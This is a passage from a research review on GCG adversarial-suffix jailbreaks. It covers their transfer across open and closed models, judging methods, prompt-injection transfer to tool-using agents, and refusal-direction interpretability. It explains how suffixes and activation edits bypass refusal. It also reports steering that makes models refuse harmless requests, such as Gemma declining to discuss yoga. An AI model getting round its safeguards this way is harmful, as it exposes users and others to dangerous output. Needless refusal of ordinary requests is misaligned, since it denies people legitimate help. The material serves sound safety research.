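| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Ensemble: any of these suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures. One passage lists 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, while the introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two together. The overall pattern is the same.

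A single suffix raised the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 from 1.8% to 47.4%, without access to the model's weights or any further search. Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was an easy target because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. On GPT-4 the gain was smaller, from 8.0% to 34.5% at best. Adding Guanaco to the search coincided with a large improvement on Claude 1 and a slight decline on GPT-4, but there was only one such suffix, so chance may explain part of either change.

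Joining the three suffixes into a longer one raised the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the input and replied with a request for clarification. The attack fails in these cases, even though the reply isn't a refusal in the usual sense.

The ensemble's 2.1% on Claude 2 is eight requests out of 388. Zou and colleagues thought a separate content filter in Claude's chat interface might have blocked some requests before the model processed them, in which case the low rate partly reflects the filter. The paper's opening figure shows a successful attack on Claude 2, but that attack also needed a preparatory exchange, so it isn't evidence that the suffix transferred by itself.

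The suffixes worked almost every time on several open models, including Pythia-12B, but much less often on ChatGLM-6B. On Pythia-12B, the plain "Sure, here's" instruction worked about as well, so the model was easy to attack even without a suffix.

When the suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers reworded the requests by hand, and nearly all of them then worked. The same suffix can therefore succeed or fail on the same request depending on how the request is worded. This suggests that a transferred suffix makes compliance more likely without fully disabling refusal.

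### What an ensemble rate measures

The ensemble in the last row had up to four attempts at each request: the three short suffixes and the joined one. Suppose that each of four suffixes works on 30% of requests. If their successes are independent, the chance that at least one works on a given request is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^4 \approx 0.76$$

If all four suffixes work on the same 30% of requests, the ensemble also works on 30%. The ensemble's success rate therefore depends on how often each suffix works and how much their successes overlap.

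On GPT-4, the suffixes' successes overlapped a great deal. The table gives success rates of 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% for three of the four suffixes. If their successes had been independent, those three together would have worked on about 65% of requests, but the ensemble of all four worked on only 46.9%. Some requests were evidently harder than others for every suffix.

The PaLM-2 figure also involves repeated sampling. Zou and colleagues set the GPT and Claude models to give the same reply every time, but left PaLM-2 on its default, partly random setting. They collected eight PaLM-2 replies to each input and counted a success if any of the eight complied, so an ensemble success could rest on one reply out of 32. If the eight replies were independent, a suffix that worked 5.4% of the time per reply would reach the table's 36.1%. Replies to the same input tend to resemble one another, so the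 true rate per reply was probably higher. Even so, PaLM-2's 66.0% is not comparable with the figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The researchers also picked the better of the two Vicuna suffixes by its performance on the test itself, which biases its score upward. The bias is probably small with two candidates, but it grows with the number of candidates and the variation between them.

Ensemble rates matter in practice because an attacker who can retry needs only one success. The single-suffix rows better show whether a particular string carries over from one model to another.

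### Why a longer search can transfer less

Zou and colleagues also tracked how well the suffix transferred while the four-model search was still running. During the first half of the run, the loss on the source models fell steeply and transfer improved, but in the second half the loss levelled off and transfer got worse. They read this as a sign of overfitting, in which an optimiser starts to exploit peculiarities of its training material.

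The search can overfit in this way because it never measures the loss on the target model. Suppose a swap lowers the loss on the source model from 0.5 to 0.4, raising the probability of the target sentence from 61% to 67%. The same swap might raise the loss on the target model from 1 to 2, cutting the probability there from 37% to 14%. GCG would still adopt it. Early in a run, many swaps probably help on both models, because the starting string has no useful effect on either. Once those are used up, the remaining improvements are more likely to be specific to the source model.

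The reported suffixes were chosen for having the lowest loss on the source models, so others may have transferred better. The same applies to later studies that chose suffixes this way.

Loss was also a poor guide to universality in *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026). The paper took suffixes that GCG had optimised for one request to Mistral-7B and attached them to unrelated requests to the same model. The suffixes worked 51.3% of the time, and those with a high loss did about as well as those with a low one. Evidently, a suffix can gain much of its general effect well before the search has finished lowering the loss.

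### Open models with stronger safety training

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested whether transfer among 13 open models depended on the kind of safety training. Six of the models, from the Llama-2, Gemma and Starling families, had gone through preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are both forms of this. The other models, including Vicuna and Guanaco, had learned only by imitating example answers.

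The measure was the gain in success rate over the same requests without a suffix. If a model complies with 10% of requests without a suffix and 45% with one, the gain is 35 percentage points. Subtracting the baseline matters for weakly trained models such as Koala-7B, which gave harmful replies to 32% of the AdvBench test requests with no attack.

Meade and colleagues began with the same combinations of source models as Zou and colleagues: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicuna models, and both Vicuna models with both Guanaco models. They optimised three suffixes for each combination and averaged the results. Some of the suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, neither of which had preference training. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one of the two Starling models, the average gain was zero, even though the tests used the same 25 requests as the search.

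Suffixes optimized on the six preference-trained models did not transfer consistently either. The team ran the search on these models, singly and in pairs from the same family, to test whether Vicuna and Guanaco had been too easy to attack and a well-defended target requires a suffix from a well-defended source. Suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa.

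This was partly a failure of the search. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised that model's rate of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points, or about three replies in 75 attempts. When the team used both Llama-2 models as sources, two of the three suffixes got no harmful replies from either one. A suffix that doesn't work on its source has no effect to transfer, so these cases provide little evidence about transfer. Each search ran for at most 24 hours, and a longer or better one might have found suffixes that worked.

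The study produced 63 suffixes from 21 sets of source models. For several target models, Meade and colleagues then picked the set that had transferred best, excluding suffixes made on the target itself. Although this selection favours the attack, Llama-2-7B-Chat and the Starling model in this comparison showed almost no gain. Koala-7B and several other models trained by imitation showed substantial gains.

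In the most informative comparison, the team trained the base version of Llama-2-7B to imitate the answers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without a suffix, the imitation gave harmful replies to an average of 0.2% of requests across five benchmarks, compared with none for the original. But GCG broke the imitation within the first few steps of the search, while the original was much slower and harder to break. A model's behaviour on plain requests is therefore a bad predictor of how it will respond to a suffix.

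Preference optimisation can't account for the whole pattern, because suffixes also failed on OpenChat-3.5, which was trained without it. System prompts may have contributed to the difference. In this study, Llama-2, Starling and OpenChat ran with a long system prompt about safety, whereas Vicuna and Guanaco had a short one that asked for helpful and polite answers. However, suffixes also failed on Gemma, which had no system prompt, and the imitation of Llama-2 was vulnerable despite being trained with the long one.

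On models trained by imitation, a suffix that worked on some requests usually worked on many others. Suffixes optimised on 25 AdvBench requests also worked on collections of requests about hate speech, controversial topics and malicious intentions such as tax fraud, but they worked less well on a set drawn from conversations collected by the AI company Anthropic. These results fill a gap in the 2023 evidence, where the new requests came from the same collection as those used to optimise the suffixes. However, the requests in the newer tests were all of similar length, and a suffix might work less well after a long one.

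### Can both studies be right?

Meade and colleagues reproduced a good part of the 2023 results, so they don't regard their own findings as a contradiction. Using the original conditions, they got similar transfer rates on four open models, and they also confirmed transfer to GPT-3.5. They objected to many readers' conclusion that a suffix found on one model can be expected to work on others.

Meade and colleagues would have called transfer reliable if most runs of GCG produced a good suffix, and consistent if a suffix from one set of source models worked on a majority of other models. Zou and colleagues had shown that some suffixes transfer to some important models, which can be true even if transfer is neither reliable nor consistent. Meade and colleagues say explicitly that suffixes that can break the preference-trained models may exist.

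The remaining difference comes largely from whether a study reports its best suffix or its average. When the later team repeated the single-model test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best of their three suffixes worked on 60% of new requests, compared with 84% in the original, and the average of the three was 38%.

The GPT-4 results are harder to interpret. In 2023 the best single suffix worked on GPT-4 about a third of the time, but Meade and colleagues found little transfer to it. Zou and colleagues had shared their results with OpenAI and other companies before publication and expected their examples to stop working. OpenAI may also have changed its filters or the model, and an outsider can't tell which, so Meade and colleagues drew their conclusions mainly from open models, whose weights stay the same.

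Suffixes have transferred to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were both trained on human preferences, so that kind of training doesn't always block transfer. The evidence supports the narrower claim that suffixes GCG finds on lightly trained open models rarely work on the more thoroughly trained open models of the same period.

### The judge

Judging hundreds of replies by hand is slow, and automatic methods give conflicting results. String matching takes the least computation. A program searches the reply for phrases typical of refusals and counts a success if it finds none. The list that Meade and colleagues reproduce from the 2023 work includes "I'm sorry", "As an AI", "I cannot" and "illegal". It also includes "Hello!", presumably because a chatbot that greets the user has ignored the request.

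String matching makes mistakes in both directions. If the model from the baking example answers a request for a rye bread recipe with a paragraph on the history of bread, the program finds no refusal and records a success. If the model gives the full recipe but adds that selling home baking is illegal in some places, the program records a refusal. False successes are a particular problem for suffixes, because a string of nonsense can easily push the reply off topic.

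Zou and colleagues allowed for human judgement in the metric, but Meade and colleagues describe it as string matching and used the phrase list when reproducing the results. For their main results they switched to Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to classify content as safe or harmful. Llama Guard doesn't count a harmless reply as a success, but it also doesn't check whether a harmful reply answers the question. Meade and colleagues generated only 64 tokens per reply, which is too few to show whether a model that begins to comply will give a complete answer.

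*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used both kinds of judge and reported two scores, one for whether the reply contained a refusal phrase and one for whether Llama Guard 2 classified it as safe. A reply can do well on one score and badly on the other, for example if it is incoherent. StrongREJECT, a benchmark from 2024, goes further by grading quality. A refusal scores zero, and any other reply scores between 0 and 1 depending on how specific and convincing it is, so "Sure, here is how" followed by generalities scores very low.

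The cleanest way to see the effect of the judge is to apply two of them to the same attack. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG directly on small open models and scored the results both by string matching and with GPT-4o as judge:

| Model attacked | Requests | String matching | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
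| Llama-3.2-1B | AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Harmful coding tasks | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Harmful coding tasks | 80.6% | 63.4% |

On AdvBench, the stricter judge rejected about a third of the successes on Qwen and about two fifths of those on Llama. On coding tasks, it rejected only about a fifth of the successes on Llama. The size of the error depends on the model and the requests, so no fixed correction would convert one judge's results into another's. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, but it at least assesses whether a reply is harmful.

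String matching fails on some reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Tan and colleagues found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b rarely used the standard refusal phrases in its chain of thought, even when it was declining a request. They used only GPT-4o to judge its responses.

### Lower rates on HarmBench

HarmBench, a benchmark from 2024, tried to standardise these choices. It supplies its own requests and a trained classifier as judge, and it runs each model with its default system prompt. Arditi and colleagues reproduce its results for GCG in a comparison of jailbreaks, in per cent:

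| Model | One suffix per request | One suffix for all requests | One suffix optimised on several models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 34.5 | 20.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama-2 13B | 28.0 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 36.0 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.5 | 73.3 | 48.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 83.5 | 75.5 | 46.0 |

In the 2023 test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, suffixes tailored to individual requests succeeded 56% of the time, and a suffix shared across requests succeeded 84% of the time. Both rates are far lower in HarmBench, where the tailored suffixes did better than the shared one. The shared suffix's advantage in 2023 may therefore have come from one lucky run or from AdvBench's requests being similar to one another.

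On the two larger Llama-2 models, the suffix optimized on several models worked better than the shared suffix optimized on the target alone. Access to a well-defended model's gradients is evidently not always an advantage. The search may get stuck on such a model, while adding one that is easier to attack can lead the search to a suffix that works on both.

The judge is only one of several possible reasons for the lower rates, because HarmBench also changed the requests and the length of the replies. The system prompt can make an even larger difference. Arditi and colleagues tested their own jailbreak, which edits a model's weights, with and without the default system prompt. On Llama-2 7B, the jailbreak succeeded 22.6% of the time with the prompt and 79.9% without it. On Qwen 7B, the prompt made hardly any difference. They didn't repeat this comparison for GCG, so the prompt's effect on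 suffixes is unknown, but a gap as large as Llama-2's could easily hide the effect of a better judge.

HarmBench's requests also seem to lower transfer rates. Wertheizer and colleagues tested suffixes made on 20 source models against five open chat models, using AdvBench requests, and 36% of the transferred attacks worked on Mistral-7B. In a smaller test with HarmBench requests and suffixes from five source models, the rate on Mistral-7B was 11.8%, and the average over all five targets was 5.3%. The two tests used different source models, so the change in requests may not explain the whole drop.

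### Newer models

All five of those targets date from 2024 or earlier, although the study is from 2026. Many experiments use even older source models. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) tests GCG on closed models with suffixes optimised on Vicuna, one for each behaviour, following a procedure from earlier work. This is convenient for comparing attacks, but it's a weak test of what transfer can achieve, because Vicuna is a 2023 model with light safety training and the search doesn't select for suffixes that work on more than one request. Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found so few successes in one direction between models that the results varied too little for a statistical analysis of the causes.

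Tan and colleagues attacked gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, directly with GCG and had a success rate of 4.0% on AdvBench and 12.3% on coding tasks. These results are evidence about the model's resistance to GCG, not about transfer. They concluded that larger models are harder to attack, but their three models came from different developers and had different safety training, so size may not be the reason. A larger search might also have done better, since theirs tested only about 20,000 candidates per run, less than a tenth of the number in the 2023 experiments.

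*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) includes a transfer test on closed models from 2025. It studies prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that someone else's AI assistant will read, such as an email or web page. The assistant in these tests could use tools, for example to send messages or make payments. GCG optimised tokens on both sides of the planted instruction, using the small open model Qwen3-4B as the source. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant carried out the planted action, which software could check without judging any text.

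The transfer test used 20 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and only strings that had worked at least once on the source. Some strings came from a search on a single task and others from a search over many tasks:

| Model | Strings from one task | Strings from many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
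| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Within the Qwen family, the strings carried over to a model almost sixty times the size of the source model and to a version that reasons at length before acting. Reasoning lowered the attack's success rate only slightly. The strings rarely worked on models outside the family, although Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception.

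Strings optimized on many tasks did worse on the source model than strings optimized on one task, but better on every other Qwen model. On Qwen3-32B they kept about three quarters of their original success rate, compared with two fifths for single-task strings. This fits the overfitting explanation, since a string that has to work on many tasks can rely less on the details of any one of them.

The figures for transfer within the Qwen family count all successful attacks, including any that would have worked with an unoptimised instruction. On Qwen3-4B, simply stating the attacker's goal worked about 25% of the time in Slack messaging tasks and 20% in banking tasks, but almost never in the other two kinds of task. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore be due to the planted instruction itself.

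The low rate on GPT-5 is partly due to the model's general resistance to planted instructions. Hofer and colleagues also used a black-box method in which one language model writes readable injections and improves them after seeing the target's responses. Even when it could see GPT-5's responses, this method succeeded in only about 5% of attempts. The figure is again much higher if any success counts. The version that searched over many tasks succeeded at least once in four independent runs on 30% of the task pairs.

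Ignoring a stranger's instructions in an email is also a different skill from refusing a user's harmful request. Many of the planted actions, such as sending a short message, would be harmless if the user had asked for them. A model could be good at only one of these skills, so these rates are not a substitute for jailbreak rates. None of the three studies measured how often a refusal-breaking suffix from an open model works on a frontier model of 2025 or 2026. Hofer and colleagues did not test suffixes against refusals, Tan and colleagues did not test transfer, and Wertheizer and colleagues used older target models.

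## What happens to a model's refusal signal when a suffix is added?

In many open chat models, refusal depends heavily on a single direction in the model's activation space. Harmful requests score higher along this direction than harmless ones. A working suffix lowers the score of a harmful request, sometimes to the level of a harmless one. In three of the four models in the largest study so far, the size of this drop was the strongest predictor of whether a suffix would work on a new request. It is harder to show that the drop causes the model to comply.

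### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded a model's activations at the template tokens after the user's message. At that point the model has processed the whole request but has not started its answer. For a given layer and template token, they averaged the activations $\mathbf{x}$ over each group and subtracted one average from the other:

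$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmful}} \mathbf{x} \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmless}} \mathbf{x}$$

Averaging cancels out most of what varies from one instruction to the next, such as its topic, and leaves what differs between the two groups. Suppose the activations of the model that refuses questions about baking have only two dimensions. If they average (5, 3) on baking questions and (1, 3) on other questions, the difference $\mathbf{r}$ is (4, 0). Scaling $\mathbf{r}$ to length one gives the direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, which is (1, 0).

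The calculation gives one candidate direction for each combination of layer and template token. To choose among them, Arditi and colleagues used another 32 instructions of each kind. They looked for the candidate that did most to stop refusals when removed and to cause them when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. They found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Only some of these models had gone through preference optimisation.

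### Removing the direction and adding it

The first test removed the direction from the model's activations:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x})$$

The term in brackets is the activation's score along the direction, so the formula sets that score to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. A baking question at (6, 2) would move to (0, 2). Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token position so that later layers could not restore the signal. They tested the models on 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. The models refused nearly all of them before the change, but afterward they refused fewer and produced harmful answers.

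The second test added $\mathbf{r}$ to the activations at one layer while the model processed a harmless request. In the baking example, this would move an ordinary question from (1, 3) to (5, 3), the average for baking questions. With $\mathbf{r}$ added, the models began refusing harmless requests. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide this information because yoga could be dangerous.

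The models stopped refusing when the direction was removed, so the direction is necessary for refusal and not just a by-product of it. Adding the direction is also enough to cause refusal. With the vector added, the models refused a question about yoga. The question contains nothing harmful, so the vector must have caused the refusal.

Llama-2 7B with its default system prompt is an exception to the finding that the direction is necessary for refusal. Arditi and colleagues' weight-editing jailbreak, which is mathematically equivalent to removing the direction, usually failed in that setting, so the model could evidently withhold most harmful answers without it.

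The evidence suggests that the tests did not work by causing general damage to the model. Llama-3 70B scored 79.9% on MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, before the weight edit and 79.8% after it. However, the edited models did consistently worse on TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its questions cover stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

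The "refusal direction" is named for what it does. Arditi and colleagues note that it might represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning. Later researchers have disputed whether refusal depends on one direction or several.

### One suffix on one small model

Arditi and colleagues then tested how an adversarial suffix affects the signal. They found a suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of their models, and chose 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refused. They ran each instruction alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. They used the random suffixes to check whether any nonsense string would have the same effect. For comparison, they also ran 128 harmless instructions that the model answered.

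The refusal signal was measured at each layer by how closely the activation at the last token pointed along the refusal direction. The signal was high for plain harmful instructions and stayed high with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it fell sharply, to about the level of harmless instructions.

Arditi and colleagues looked at the model's attention heads to find out where the signal was lost. Each layer's attention step consists of several heads working in parallel, each with its own weighting of earlier tokens. Each head adds a vector to the residual stream, and that vector's score along the refusal direction is the head's contribution to the refusal signal. The team picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful instructions. These heads contributed much less with the adversarial suffix than with no suffix or a random one. They also gave less weight to the instruction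 and more to the suffix, a shift that *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) later examined in detail.

The random suffixes rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that any added text distracts the model from the request. But the experiment covered only one small model and one suffix, which the team had selected because it worked. It therefore could not show whether a larger drop in the refusal signal makes a suffix more likely to succeed.

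Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, had some evidence on that point, because they compared successful attacks with failed ones. They reduced each activation to two dimensions using principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which data vary most. They then drew a line from the centre of a set of harmful requests to the centre of a set of harmless ones, and measured how far along this line the attacked requests still were from the harmless centre. The results for GCG were:

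| Model | No attack | Failed attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 85.0 | 72.6 | 45.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 59.1 | 49.3 | 27.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.4 | 41.7 | 39.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 71.5 | 40.7 | 38.3 |

Each model's distances are on a different scale, so they can only be compared within a row. In every row, the successful attacks ended up closest to the harmless requests. But failed attacks moved in the same direction, and on Llama-3 and Gemma they got almost as far. Gemma also separated harmful and harmless requests poorly to begin with. With PAIR, a method in which another language model rewrites the request, Gemma's failed attacks moved slightly further than its successful ones.

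### Measuring what a suffix does

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) studied far more suffixes in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, the published version of a 2025 paper. They used Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, they ran GCG 100 times with different random seeds, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model. Llama-3 70B judged the replies, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of its verdicts agreed with 98.65%.

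They defined three quantities, all measured at the token that marks the end of the user's message. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the activation at that token for a request without a suffix, $\mathbf{a}'$ the activation for the same request with a suffix, and $\mathbf{v}$ the model's refusal direction.

**Refusal connectivity** is the request's score along the refusal direction before the suffix is added:

$$s = \langle \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{v} \rangle$$

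**Suffix push** is how much the suffix lowers that score:

$$\Delta^{\text{push}} = \langle \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{v} \rangle - \langle \mathbf{a}', \mathbf{v} \rangle$$

**Orthogonal shift** is how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions. If $\mathbf{p}(\mathbf{a})$ is the part of $\mathbf{a}$ that lies along the refusal direction, then

$$\delta^{\perp} = \left\| \big(\mathbf{a}' - \mathbf{p}(\mathbf{a}')\big) - \big(\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{p}(\mathbf{a})\big) \right\|$$

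In the two-dimensional example, the refusal direction is (1, 0), so the first coordinate is the refusal score. Suppose the rye bread question is at (6, 2), and a suffix moves it to (1, 5). The refusal connectivity is 6. The score falls from 6 to 1, so the push is 5. The other coordinate rises from 2 to 5, so the orthogonal shift is 3.

Suppose another suffix moves the question to (6, 8). The refusal score has not changed, so the push is zero, but the orthogonal shift is 6. This shift makes the activation point less closely along the refusal direction. Its cosine similarity with that direction falls from 0.95 to 0.60, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

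Arditi and colleagues used cosine similarity, so a large movement in other directions could in principle have caused part of the drop they saw. The smaller contributions from the attention heads suggest that the refusal score itself also fell. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues measured the two effects separately, using the refusal score for the push along the refusal direction and a different measure for movement in other directions.

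In a real model, the orthogonal shift is a single length that combines changes in thousands of directions, so two suffixes with the same shift may affect the model quite differently.

### What predicts success

Before fitting any statistics, the team compared the three most successful and three least successful suffixes for each model. The least successful suffixes barely reduced the alignment with the refusal direction, while the most successful reduced it greatly. This extends Arditi and colleagues' observation to four more models and adds a comparison with real suffixes that mostly failed.

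The team then used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of success change with each quantity. They put all the quantities on a common scale, so that one unit is one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation. A positive coefficient means that more of the quantity goes with more success. The upper half of the table comes from regressions on one quantity at a time, the lower half from a regression on all three together:

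| Quantity | Qwen2.5 | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Refusal connectivity, alone | 0.31 (n.s.) | −1.54 | 0.08 (n.s.) | 0.07 (n.s.) |
| Push, jointly | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, jointly | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Refusal connectivity, jointly | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (n.s.) |

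Here "n.s." means not statistically significant. The joint regression also included terms for how the quantities interact, which were mostly much smaller.

For a typical request and suffix on Qwen, with all three quantities at their averages, the fitted chance of success is about 3%. Raising the push by one standard deviation increases it to about 39%. On Llama-3.2, the same increase almost triples the odds, but the chance of success rises only from 0.14% to 0.41%.

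Push has the largest joint coefficient on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity does. Refusal connectivity varies more across requests on Vicuna than on the other models, so one standard deviation is a larger change there, which may partly explain the exception.

The joint coefficients for push and connectivity have opposite signs on the three models where both are significant. This would be expected if an attack's success depends mainly on the request's final refusal score, which is defined as the connectivity (the starting score) minus the push. A request that starts at 6 and is pushed back by 5 finishes at 1, and so does one that starts at 3 and is pushed back by 2. On this account, a high starting score makes the attack harder, but a stronger push can make up for it.

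The orthogonal shift looks important when analyzed alone but much less so in the joint regression, where its coefficient turns negative on Vicuna and Llama-2. Suffixes that move an activation a long way probably tend to move it in many directions at once. If so, much of the shift's apparent effect is due to the push that accompanies it.

Similarity between two requests, such as the rye bread question and one about sourdough, added little to predicting whether a suffix made for one would work on the other. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the model's activations for the two requests, and added it to the joint regression. Its coefficients were 0.25 on Qwen, −0.05 on Vicuna, 0.62 on Llama-2 and 0.25 on Llama-3.2, all far below those for push. A request's topic evidently matters less than how strongly the model tends to refuse it and how much the suffix weakens that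 tendency.

In the regression, the three quantities and their interactions account for about 69% of the variation in the fitted odds for Qwen, but only 19% for Llama-3.2, the most resistant model. Another 47% of the variation for Llama-3.2 comes from consistent differences between individual requests and suffixes that the three quantities don't capture.

### What a correlation over 990,000 pairs can show

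The number of pairs overstates the amount of evidence, because the pairs are not independent. Every pair involves one of the same 100 requests, and each suffix appears in 99 pairs. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues allowed for this by letting each request and each suffix have its own baseline rate of success. This correction matters for refusal connectivity, because a request has only one value for it, however many suffixes the researchers try. Any conclusion about connectivity therefore rests on 100 data points. That is why a coefficient of 0.31 for connectivity on Qwen isn't significant, while a coefficient of 0.08 for the orthogonal shift on Vicuna is. An increase of one standard deviation in the orthogonal shift raises the odds of success by only 8%, so with this many pairs, an effect can be statistically significant even when it is small.

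The data show a strong link between push and success in four models with different training, and the link isn't limited to a few unusual suffixes. But all the suffixes came from GCG, all the requests came from one benchmark, and the largest model has 13 billion parameters.

The correlation between push and success also doesn't show that the push causes the success. The researchers measured the refusal score just before the model began its answer. If a suffix made the model comply in some other way, the score might fall as a result, and push would still predict success. Arditi and colleagues made a causal link more plausible by showing that removing the refusal direction usually stops refusal. But they removed it completely, at every layer and position, whereas a suffix reduces the activation along it by a varying amount and changes much else.

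The team ran the same regression on transfer between Llama-3.2 and Qwen, with 9,900 pairs in each direction. Suffixes made on Llama-3.2, the harder model to attack, worked on Qwen more often than the reverse. For transfer from Llama-3.2 to Qwen, the coefficients were 1.34 for push and −1.26 for refusal connectivity, similar to the pattern for suffixes made on Qwen itself. Suffixes made on Qwen very rarely worked on Llama-3.2, and no coefficient was significant in that direction, but that doesn't mean push is unimportant there.

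### Changing the push on purpose

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues ran two direct tests for causation, each changing one of the quantities to see whether the success rate also changed. Both effects were small.

In the first experiment, Vicuna rephrased each request ten times, and the researchers checked whether versions with higher refusal connectivity were harder to attack. They were slightly harder, with a correlation of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama-3.2. The larger correlation accounts for about 3% of the variation. Vicuna's instructions also allowed it to recast a request as a hypothetical scenario, which could affect the answer independently of refusal connectivity.

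In the second experiment, the team changed GCG's loss on Llama-3.2 so that the search also favoured suffixes with a larger push. They used 20 requests and tried several strengths for the new term. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best strength but fell below 1% at a higher one. A similar term for the orthogonal shift raised the rate from 1.5% to 2.7% at best, but the highest strength cut it to 0.1%. The second comparison is particularly uncertain because it used only five suffixes per request and each rate is the best of six.

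These results agree in direction with the regression. The decline at higher strengths suggests that moving an activation away from refusal is not enough alone, or that the extra term prevents the search from making the model begin with the target sentence.

Lin and colleagues got a much larger effect from a similar experiment. They replaced GCG's usual objective with one that rewards movement towards the harmless requests, and success on Llama-2-13B rose from 26% to 62%. They measured success on the requests used in the search, whereas Ball, Hasrati and colleagues were mainly interested in transfer to other requests. Lin and colleagues also checked the replies during the search and stopped as soon as one succeeded, because moving too far could lead to off-topic replies. This may be why they didn't see the decline that the other team saw.

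### Putting the signal back

Researchers can also leave the suffix in place and undo its effect on the activations. If the model then refuses, the change they reversed must have contributed to the attack.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) computed a "jailbreak vector" for each of many kinds of jailbreak, which is the average change in activation when the jailbreak is added to a harmful request. They then subtracted the vector at each token while the model processed requests that had been successfully jailbroken. Subtracting the vector for GCG suffixes stopped every successful jailbreak they tested, of every kind, on Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Qwen1.5-14B. When they subtracted a random vector of the same length instead, 57% to 66% of the jailbreaks on these models still worked.

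The researchers also added the GCG vector to plain harmful requests. The three models then complied with 79% to 93% of them, compared with at most 19% for a random vector. So the average effect of many suffixes, each made for a single request, is enough to break refusal without any suffix in the input.

Vectors from readable jailbreaks could also stop suffixes. One such jailbreak makes the model follow odd style rules, such as avoiding long words. Subtracting its vector stopped every jailbreak tested on Vicuna-7B and Qwen1.5-14B, including the GCG suffixes, so very different inputs seem to share some internal effect. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports something similar for harmful requests in different languages. Its vector was the average difference between requests that had got past refusal and requests that had not. Subtracting this vector made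 the model refuse nearly all the requests that had previously got past refusal.

A jailbreak vector contains everything that the jailbreak changes on average, so these experiments don't isolate the refusal direction. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery looked separately at a direction for harmfulness, and found that most of the jailbreaks that worked lowered the score along it. But the kinds that lowered it most were not the most successful. On Qwen1.5-14B, a prompt that asks the model to play an evil confidant worked 97% of the time, though it lowered the score relatively little. This is compatible with the findings on push, because a pattern among suffixes of one kind may not hold across jailbreaks as different as role play and gibberish.

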